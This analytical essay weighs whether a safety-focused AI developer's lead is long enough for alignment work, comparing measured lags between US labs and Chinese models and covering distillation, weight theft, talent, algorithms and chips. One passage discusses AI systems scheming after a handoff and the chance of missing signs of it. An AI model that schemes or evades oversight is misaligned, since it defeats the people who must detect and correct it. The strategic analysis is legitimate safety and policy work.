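A usable lead of two years is enough if the work needs four months or one year. The chance of that is 10 percent plus 15 percent, or 25 percent. The next table repeats this calculation for three leads, at the original speed and with all safety work going three times as fast. In the last column, AI triples the speed of only two-thirds of the work, because people have to do the remaining third at the original speed.

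| Usable lead | Original speed | Three times as fast | Three times as fast for two-thirds of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 years | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 years | 50% | 75% | 75% |

When all the work goes three times as fast, a six-month lead is as good as a two-year lead at the original speed, and a two-year lead is as good as a ten-year one. These figures illustrate the case for relying on a careful company, which is that AI labour can make up for time the company does not have.

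The last column shows how fragile that case can be. If a third of the work stays slow, the whole job takes five-ninths of its original time. A one-year job then takes about 6.7 months, three weeks longer than the six-month lead. A four-year job takes nearly 27 months, which exceeds the two-year lead by less than three months. Because these margins are small, slightly different assumptions would restore some of the gain. The ten-year lead keeps all of its gain because it leaves much more room for slow work.

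The answer also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. An optimist might give a 60 percent chance that the work needs only four months. A six-month lead would then be enough at least 60 percent of the time, and a treaty would be worth its dangers only if it improved on that chance by enough. A pessimist might give a 90 percent chance that the work needs 15 years or more. A lead of six months or two years would then be enough at most 10 percent of the time, even if the work went at triple speed, and the pessimist would see little point in arguing about which lead a company could get.

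These percentages cover only the chance of finishing the work in time. The developer would still have to know that it had succeeded and deal with its rivals.

### Evidence from 2026

People who run alignment research at the leading companies do not think the work is nearly finished. In an early September blog post called "An Alien Mind", OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

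Neither Pachocki nor Hubinger said how long the work would take. Pachocki's judgement is a reason to slow down soon, but the slowdown it supports could last months or years. Hubinger's is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on a fixed lead. If nobody has a plan, nobody can list the remaining steps, so any estimate of the total time is partly a guess about work no one has thought of yet.

Geoffrey Irving, who has started a nonprofit called Resolution to pursue neglected safety research, is somewhat more hopeful. In June, Irving told Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that the leading companies' broadly similar safety plans could work, but nobody had a strong argument that they would. Irving expects a crucial "phase shift" as models become smarter than people. If that is right, success with today's models is weaker evidence about later ones than it appears, and researchers may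 have to redo some of the work.

The best support for the view that months could be enough is how much research AI can now do. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", although it also raised serious unresolved questions about the safety of using AI to build more powerful AI. Two days later, according to Axios, the company revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

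A system that can solve a problem that hard can probably contribute to hard parts of alignment. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and there is no equivalent check for an argument that an AI will stay honest once it is smarter than the people testing it. The proof is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up research whose results people can verify, but much weaker evidence that it can speed up the slow third of the work in the example above.

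Faster research also brings dangerous AI closer. Suppose AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability research. Safety work that would have taken a year now takes six months, but the developer also has only half as long to do it, so it gains nothing. A developer with a lead can stop improving its AI and keep using it for safety research, which gives it the higher speed without the shorter deadline. Automated research therefore makes pausing more valuable compared with racing.

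### Extra time before or during takeoff

A developer or government that can delay AI for only a limited number of months has to choose when to use them. One reason to wait is that later AI systems can do more of the safety research and are more likely to show the problems that researchers need to solve. Redwood Research also expects additional time to be easier to get once AI is more capable, though it is not sure of this.

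Other work has to start early. Governments need time to pass laws and train inspectors, and companies need time to protect their models from theft. More capable AI may not speed these things up much. Safety research is also less risky when the AI is weak. If running a nearly uncontrollable system for research carried a 1 percent chance of disaster each month, the chance over nine months would be about 9 percent. Nine months of research on today's models should be much safer, although it would also be less useful. Slowing down early can also shrink the lead less than it seems to, because rivals that mainly copy the leader slow down too.

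Redwood Research would divide the time differently depending on how much there is:

- With only a small delay available, it would spend more of it late, at the highest level of capability that developers can make somewhat safe.
- With about ten years, it would slow down throughout the takeoff, spend part of the time at the highest level reached before the handoff, and leave some for the AI systems afterward.
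- With decades, it would slow all capability progress or pause almost immediately, and explore other ways to reduce the risk, such as enhancing human intelligence.

This helps explain why the camps disagree about when to stop as well as for how long. A company that can pause for only six months has a good reason to wait until its AI can help with the safety work. Supporters of a decades-long halt expect to have enough time without that help, so they have little reason to risk building more capable AI first.

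The developer must also decide how much of its lead to leave for the AI systems after the handoff. With a nine-month lead, Greenblatt's rough figure would suggest spending about eight months before the handoff and leaving one. If the AI systems turned out to need three, they would run out of time. If the developer handed off three months earlier to be safe, it might miss signs that the systems were scheming, and the extra time would then help the schemers. Greenblatt does not expect anyone to know the right division in advance, and thinks that with very little time left it could even make sense to hand off to AI systems that are probably scheming, as a desperate gamble.

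## How far ahead the leaders are now

A lead is easier to measure than the time safety work needs. Researchers count the months between the release of the leader's model and the release of a follower's first model to match its score. If they use a single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks), the result can depend on one skill that a company happened to train hard. Combined indices reduce this problem by putting the results of many benchmarks on one scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

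This method gives the calendar lag rather than the catch-up time, so nobody can measure a gap until a follower has closed it.

### One model with several lags

The Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out on December 11, 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore just over six months behind.

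Other tests of the same model gave different estimates of the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found a lag of 3.4 months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills and found a lag of four to seven months, depending on task length.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model it matched | Lag |
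|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber skills (CAISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| Long cyber exercises (AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | About 7 months |

The longest of the five lags is twice the shortest, although all five describe the same model. Saying that China is a certain number of months behind therefore means little without naming the test.

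### Between American companies

In mid-September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI found that a gap of eight points corresponded to about four months in the first months of 2026, so two points is roughly one month of progress. The two-point gap is also well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's range of plausible values for GPT-5.2, which it scored at 152, ran from about 149 to 157.

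The ranking also changes with the date and the test. In June, Anthropic led by two points, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. In September, Astra led on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra led by 59 percent to 52 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. But MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Fable 5.1 led by 66 to 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

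If the scale stayed the same, the best score on that index rose by roughly two and a half points a month between March and September, which would make Anthropic's five-point lead equal to about two months of progress. Depending on the index, Anthropic was either about two months ahead of OpenAI in September or one month behind.

Both companies have since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which held the top two places on Epoch's index in November. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial of these and four other models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Small differences at the top of an index may therefore be a poor guide to which company's AI would be more useful for research.

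### Between the United States and China

Every model to top Epoch's index from 2023 through the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. CAISI's results for 2026 are close to that average. In the spring, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, and in July it put GLM-5.2 six months behind.

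A week after that, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and some observers thought the gap had vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. American officials had been relying on estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. Mowshowitz, who was less impressed, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind and most likely six. He wrote that the gap was fewer months than before but that "the months are denser now", because AI was improving faster.

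The newest scores are closer still. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in late October, three points below the best American model. At the index's recent pace, three points is five or six weeks of progress. This is the strongest evidence that the gap has nearly closed, but it comes from the index that also rated GLM-5.2 most favorably. If the index favors Kimi to the same degree, CAISI's method would give a lag of two or three months.

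Percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7 percent. A score gap that small can still take months to close. On CAISI's test of advanced school mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but the questions had become too easy to separate the two models.

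### Between closed and open-weight models

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so this gap overlaps heavily with the national one. Epoch AI's average gap across all abilities was three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives more recent figures for narrower skills, with gaps of about seven months for visual and spatial reasoning in September and six to seven months for hacking in October. AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten for earlier models.

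A Chinese company may also have a better model than the one it publishes. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping more of their best models private. If so, the gap measured from open-weight models is an upper limit on how far behind China is.

For a leader that wants to slow down, the open-weight gap is the time until anyone with the right hardware can run a model as capable as its current one. CAISI notes that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. In October, Epoch showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

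### Why public scores mislead

#### Scores that flatter followers

Developers can train their models for widely used tests, and test questions can leak into training data. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI then tested GLM-5.2 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. It scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5, and was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

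Kimi K3 shows a similar pattern. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks published by its developer, Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). American and British government testers then examined its hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

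Moonshot may simply not have emphasised hacking. The Decoder suggests distillation as another explanation, because copying a stronger model's answers can transfer some abilities better than others. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

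#### Scores that hide the leaders' strength

Public tests can also understate how capable the leaders' models are. American companies put safeguards around their released models that block many hacking requests, so a tester who uses the public version may record a refusal as a failure. CAISI avoided this by testing versions with those outer safeguards switched off.

A larger problem is that companies use new models internally before anyone outside can test them. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, Anthropic's Mythos finished training in January 2026, staff began using it in February, and selected partners got a preview in April. Anthropic held it back because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The public could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out in June, about five months after Mythos finished training.

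The delay between training and release changes the measured lead. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 appeared in August and slightly beat the newer Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws, though it was far behind at turning flaws into working attacks. If it had fully matched the original Mythos, which is a generous assumption, the lag would be four months from Mythos's April preview or seven from the end of its training. Z.ai must also have had GLM-5.3 for some time before releasing it, so the true lag would be between the two, and probably closer to seven months, because a follower has less reason to delay.

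Anthropic has said that it has internal models better than Mythos, and OpenAI's Millennium Prize proof also came from an unreleased model. These cases show that hidden leads exist, but only Mythos has enough dates to measure one. Anthropic held Mythos back for unusual reasons, so its delay of three to five months was probably longer than normal.

### The gap in computing power

The gap in compute is much larger than any gap in model quality. Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis of product plans showing that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the same percentages and says they rest on very generous assumptions about Huawei, including production of two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.

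Epoch AI similarly puts Huawei's 2026 output below 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which China cannot yet make in large enough quantities. Epoch thinks Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory.

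These figures exaggerate the disadvantage of Chinese developers, who also use foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. When imports are counted along with domestic production, about 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That ratio of about seven to one is somewhat below the nine to one that Parrack estimates and the eleven to one that Anthropic hopes for. It still leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

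### Why so much more compute buys so few months

This is partly because no developer has a whole country's chips. The AI Futures Project once estimated that the United States had five times China's compute but only a three-to-six-month lead, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. Epoch AI adds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

But division among companies cannot explain everything. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind on CAISI's measure.

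Some of that money pays for serving customers. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, so the American companies probably need far more chips to answer customers' requests, which leaves fewer for research.

Spending on compute is also growing so fast that a large gap between companies amounts to a fairly short lag. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that spends a tenth as much today is spending what Anthropic spent about 20 months ago. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, so a company spending a tenth as much as OpenAI would be about 25 months behind. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, so the lag in computing power would be shorter.

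Even then, followers are over a year further behind in spending than in quality. A follower can make up much of that difference by copying the leader's models and methods, so compute may still matter even though the quality gap is small.

### Whether any careful company is ahead

A company can use up only the lead it has over its nearest rival, and in 2026 that rival is American. People disagree about which developers count as careful. Anthropic is the most obvious candidate, since it agreed to outside evaluators and a waiting period before either was required. By the September scores, it was anywhere from one month behind OpenAI to two months ahead.

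Anthropic may have had a longer lead in private. When Mythos finished training in January, OpenAI had released nothing comparable. But GPT-5.5 was available for testing by April. CAISI found it nearly as good as Mythos Preview at rewriting programs and slightly better at one set of hacking challenges, though much weaker at building complete attacks. On a generous estimate, Anthropic was about three months ahead, and OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for part of that time.

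If Anthropic had a two-month lead today and kept one month in reserve, it could slow down for about four weeks. That is less than the six weeks it is already delaying its next training run, and far less than the two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C. OpenAI would be no better placed if it were the careful developer, because its largest measured lead over Anthropic is about a month. Either company could have a much stronger private model, but it could not safely base a slowdown on that advantage without knowing what its rival was also keeping private.

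## How models, talent and algorithms spread

Chinese companies with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed about half a year behind them, partly because much of what the leaders know and build spreads to other companies. Followers use models that others publish, copy models that others sell, hire experienced researchers, and read about new methods or rediscover them. They also get American chips despite export controls. All of this shortens the lead that a careful developer could use to work on safety, and most ways of preventing it have drawbacks.

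### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back, because anyone can copy the files. After that, the main obstacle for users is the cost of the hardware, which is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running models to about a third each year.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between hundreds of models. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter, so the ranking overstates the Chinese models' popularity.

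These releases mostly help smaller developers, who can start from a nearly up-to-date model instead of training their own. They do little to help a Chinese frontier company catch up with American ones, since the published models are months behind.

How long this continues depends on a few companies that often change their policies. Meta's chief executive once called open-source AI the path forward, but the company later moved toward closed models, and then said it planned to open some of them "eventually". Alibaba has been publishing less, while Baidu began publishing after DeepSeek's success. A government could ban such releases at home, but foreign companies could continue them. A ban would also deprive independent safety researchers of the models they can examine most closely.

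### Distillation

To distil a competitor's model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy improves more if the answers show the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is also an ordinary way for companies to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to companies distilling someone else's model without permission and through fake accounts.

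The reported campaigns have grown quickly since Anthropic's February count of 16 million exchanges. In June the company told two American senators that people linked to Alibaba had collected 28.8 million in about six weeks, according to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on campaigns by seven Chinese developers, gives the largest counts.

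| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The counts cover different periods, so the table is a poor guide to which company copies most. The numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank, warns that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's earlier counts.

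#### How much it helps

The number of exchanges does not measure how much a follower gains from them. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company match a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distillation does not need much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

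Smaller copies lose more ability. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. Models distilled from it scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. A follower therefore still needs enough compute to train and run a large model.

People disagree about what Chinese companies would lose without distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls it the core of their strategy. The agencies say distillation greatly shortens development, and that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

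*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mainly give a model a good start. The biggest gains come afterward, when the model attempts problems that a computer can mark and learns from its own successes. Someone else's answers are little use at that stage. DeepSeek once trained a reasoning model this way with no borrowed examples, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay local experts to write examples, as American companies do. Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so the researcher has a stake in the question, as Anthropic does.

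The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot replies that the 37 days between the two releases were too short for that, according to *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. He thinks distillation matters less as companies put more work into later training, though it remains useful when a model enters a new field. The agencies published no evidence that would settle the matter.

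The size of the campaigns is good evidence that these companies find distillation worth the trouble, but they may use it to save money rather than because they need it to catch up. If the Zyphra researcher and Lambert are right, cutting off access would make catching up slower and more expensive without preventing it.

#### What slows it

Companies can ban the accounts of suspected copiers, but when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another set. The security agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers suspected copiers get, but a company that did this would sometimes give worse answers to honest customers by mistake.

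Stronger safeguards have had some effect. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. So a careful company can protect its own model, but a follower may get similar skills from a less careful competitor.

Some of the access is legal. The *Financial Times* reported in July that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, though American rules blocked a few of the most advanced models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, its head of national security told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025).

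The surest way to protect a model is to keep it private. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. But a company that keeps its best model private gives up income, and fewer outsiders can find out what the model does.

### Theft of finished models

Distillation copies part of a model's ability, while a thief who takes the parameters gets all of it. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop criminal gangs and many dishonest employees. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states.

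OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to a *Financial Times* story of December 4 that cited two people familiar with the matter (reported in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives frontier companies about the same rating. These ratings describe how well the companies could resist a theft and are not evidence that one has happened.

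Theft is especially damaging to a leader that has paused. Suppose a company nine months ahead stops adding capability and spends its lead on safety. If a rival steals its best model in the first month, the rival has an equally capable model about eight months early. The leader may still have more chips and so be able to run more copies, but it can no longer assume that it has eight months before anyone else builds on that model. If the leader had kept improving its AI, the stolen model would at least have become out of date.

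*AI companies aren't planning to secure* also argues that if rivals can immediately steal AI that greatly speeds up research, a developer cannot give safety much priority without losing the race. Yet companies' published plans aim only for security level 3 or 4, even for powerful AI.

Stronger protection slows a company's work and takes a long time to build. A company that waits until it needs level 5 probably won't be able to get there quickly, but one that starts early slows down while its competitors continue. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* therefore argues that even a safety-focused company should not adopt level 5 alone. This is a good argument for a law requiring all frontier companies to improve their security together, since none would then fall behind its domestic competitors.

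### People who change jobs

Researchers take what they know to their next employer. They may forget some details, but they know which experiments failed and which idea worked, and this can save a lagging developer months of searching. If only a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI, as Scher and colleagues think, a few job changes could matter a lot.

Researchers in the United States can move to a competitor without changing countries, which makes it hard for any one company to stay ahead. Movement between the United States and China has mostly favoured the United States. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI calculates that the American pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for prices, and thinks this helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay.

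Immigration policy could change where AI researchers work. Chhabra says China trains far more science and engineering graduates than the United States and is less vulnerable to disruption in the flow of foreign talent. If Washington made it harder for Chinese researchers to stay, it might prevent some leaks, but it would also send trained people to the companies it wants to keep behind. Some critics of the Trump administration fear that it is taking this risk.

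Nobody has measured how many months of its lead a company loses when researchers leave. Companies could try to keep researchers with stricter contracts, but these would also make it harder for researchers to leave over safety concerns. A careful company also benefits from researchers' freedom to change employers when it recruits from less careful ones.

### Published ideas and rediscovery

Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it. Frontier companies now keep more of their methods secret, but a secret method protects a lead only until someone else works it out, which is much easier once they know it is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the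 shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited information.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the result as a cycle in which a frontier company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. It counts three such eras: early scaling, reasoning, and the present one of AI agents. The size of a company's lead therefore depends partly on when someone measures it. A careful company would do best to slow down just after its own advance, when its competitors have the most to work out.

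Rediscovering even a simple idea takes time. Epoch AI notes that a follower that instantly understood a new model would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Leaders also learn from the papers that DeepSeek and others publish. Copying therefore helps followers stay close more than it helps them get ahead.

### How soon a follower catches up

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed each year to train a model of a fixed capability, although much of the reduction comes from better training data. If the amount needed falls tenfold in a year, a company can match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute.

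Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability, but estimates of its speed vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Earlier estimates were lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, which is roughly a three- to fourfold reduction a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of two- to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets about sixtyfold with one way of weighting the data.

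The estimates vary so much because companies rarely say how much compute they used, and few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI's author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks the compute requirement falls severalfold a year.

Suppose a follower has one tenth of the leader's compute and access to equally good methods. It can match the leader's current model once its methods and its own growing supply of compute make up the factor of ten:

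*months to catch up = 12 × log(10) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain × yearly growth in the follower's compute)*

The middle column below assumes that the follower's compute stays the same, which is a yearly growth factor of 1. The last column assumes that it grows fivefold a year, the recent rate for the largest training runs.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower's compute stays fixed | Follower's compute grows fivefold a year |
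|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

With tenfold progress and growing compute, the follower needs seven months. This is close to CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was six months behind, but the match supports the estimate only mildly, because other combinations would fit almost as well.

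The follower needs seven months to match the leader's current model. If the leader keeps improving at the same rate, the follower stays seven months behind. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in seven months, provided that methods keep improving as fast without the leader's help. If progress slows from tenfold to threefold because there is less to copy, catching up takes ten months instead.

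The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much distillation helps the follower. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a third, the remaining gap is about 3.3 times instead of ten. With tenfold progress a year, the follower then catches up in about six months instead of twelve, or four instead of seven if its compute is growing. By this estimate, ending distillation would lengthen the lead by three to six months, though the real gain would probably be smaller because estimates of yearly progress already include some distillation.

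#### Whether the gains need large scale

The calculation assumes that a better method helps a small developer as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges this. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design for training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient for runs 30 times larger. On that trend, a developer with ten times the compute gets about 2.6 times as much benefit from the new design.

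When the researchers extended their results to the scale of 2023 models, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88 percent of the gains. Most of the other improvements they tested were small and helped developers of every size equally.

If later advances follow this pattern, small followers will take longer to catch up. Suppose methods improve tenfold a year at the leader's scale but only threefold at the follower's. A follower with a fixed supply of compute would then need 25 months instead of 12 to get a tenfold improvement. This is reassuring for a leader worried about hobbyists with a few chips, but less so for one worried about a company like Z.ai, which trains at a scale not very far below the frontier and would still get much of the benefit of better methods.

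There are good reasons not to rely on the finding. The researchers extrapolated from experiments using at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs about 100,000 times larger. They did not test improvements in data or in later stages of training, which have recently mattered more. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than methods that need larger scale.

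*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were looking for them, expecting to have more compute each year. Developers short of chips would have reason to look for other methods, and Epoch AI says scarcity already pushes companies like DeepSeek to take risks on ideas that save compute.

### Chips

The main American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment date from October 2022, but smugglers still get large numbers of chips past them. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because American law controls the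 sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

The controls have still made a difference. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American firms probably produced about a hundred times as many. Anthropic says executives at leading Chinese AI companies name the shortage of compute as a main obstacle and blame the controls for it. The executives have little reason to exaggerate the controls' effect, although complaining could help get them loosened.

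Tighter enforcement would probably add more to the lead than a campaign against fake accounts, since a follower needs chips for everything it does, including distillation. But regulating rented compute means telling data centres in friendly countries whom they may serve. American chip companies would lose sales, and China would have more reason to build its own chip industry, as Ding argues. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay open for two or three years and is much less sure after that.

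### Whether automated research makes leads grow

Copying helps followers catch up with the leader. Automated AI research could instead widen the gap, which is why Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound. Epoch AI agrees that automation could widen the gap, even if the ratio of the leader's compute to the followers' stays the same.

There are signs that the speed-up has begun. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a study of the developers of OpenAI's Codex programming tool. In the second quarter of 2025, they completed a piece of code that would normally take very high effort on about 2 percent of their working days. A year later, they did so on about 8 percent. These figures cover only programming, but programming is a large part of research work.

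How far the process goes depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Researchers describe this with a number called the returns to research. If doubling all the research effort so far would more than double efficiency, the returns are above 1, and each improvement makes the next come faster. If the returns are below 1, the process slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

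One Epoch AI writer leans toward thinking that a shortage of compute will prevent a runaway process, because some new methods work only in larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the compute available to use them. The highest capability a developer can reach is then the square of its compute. A company with ten times as many chips could become a hundred times as capable, but could not go further without more chips. The shortage would slow the takeoff but increase the leader's advantage.

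A simple model shows how copying and automation work against each other. Measure capability in points. Each year the leader gains a certain number, and the follower gains fewer through its own work but also copies some of what separates them. The gap stops changing when copying makes up for the difference in speed:

*gap = (leader's speed − follower's own speed) ÷ copying rate*

A copying rate of 2 means the follower closes a sixth of the gap each month. All the numbers in this table are invented.

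| Case | Leader's speed | Follower's own speed | Copying rate | Gap | Time behind | Catch-up time if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 24 | 12 | 2 | 6 points | 3 months | 4 months |
| Both twice as fast | 48 | 24 | 2 | 12 points | 3 months | 4 months |
| Only the leader twice as fast | 48 | 12 | 2 | 18 points | 4.5 months | 8 months |
| Only the leader twice as fast, half the copying | 48 | 12 | 1 | 36 points | 9 months | 17 months |

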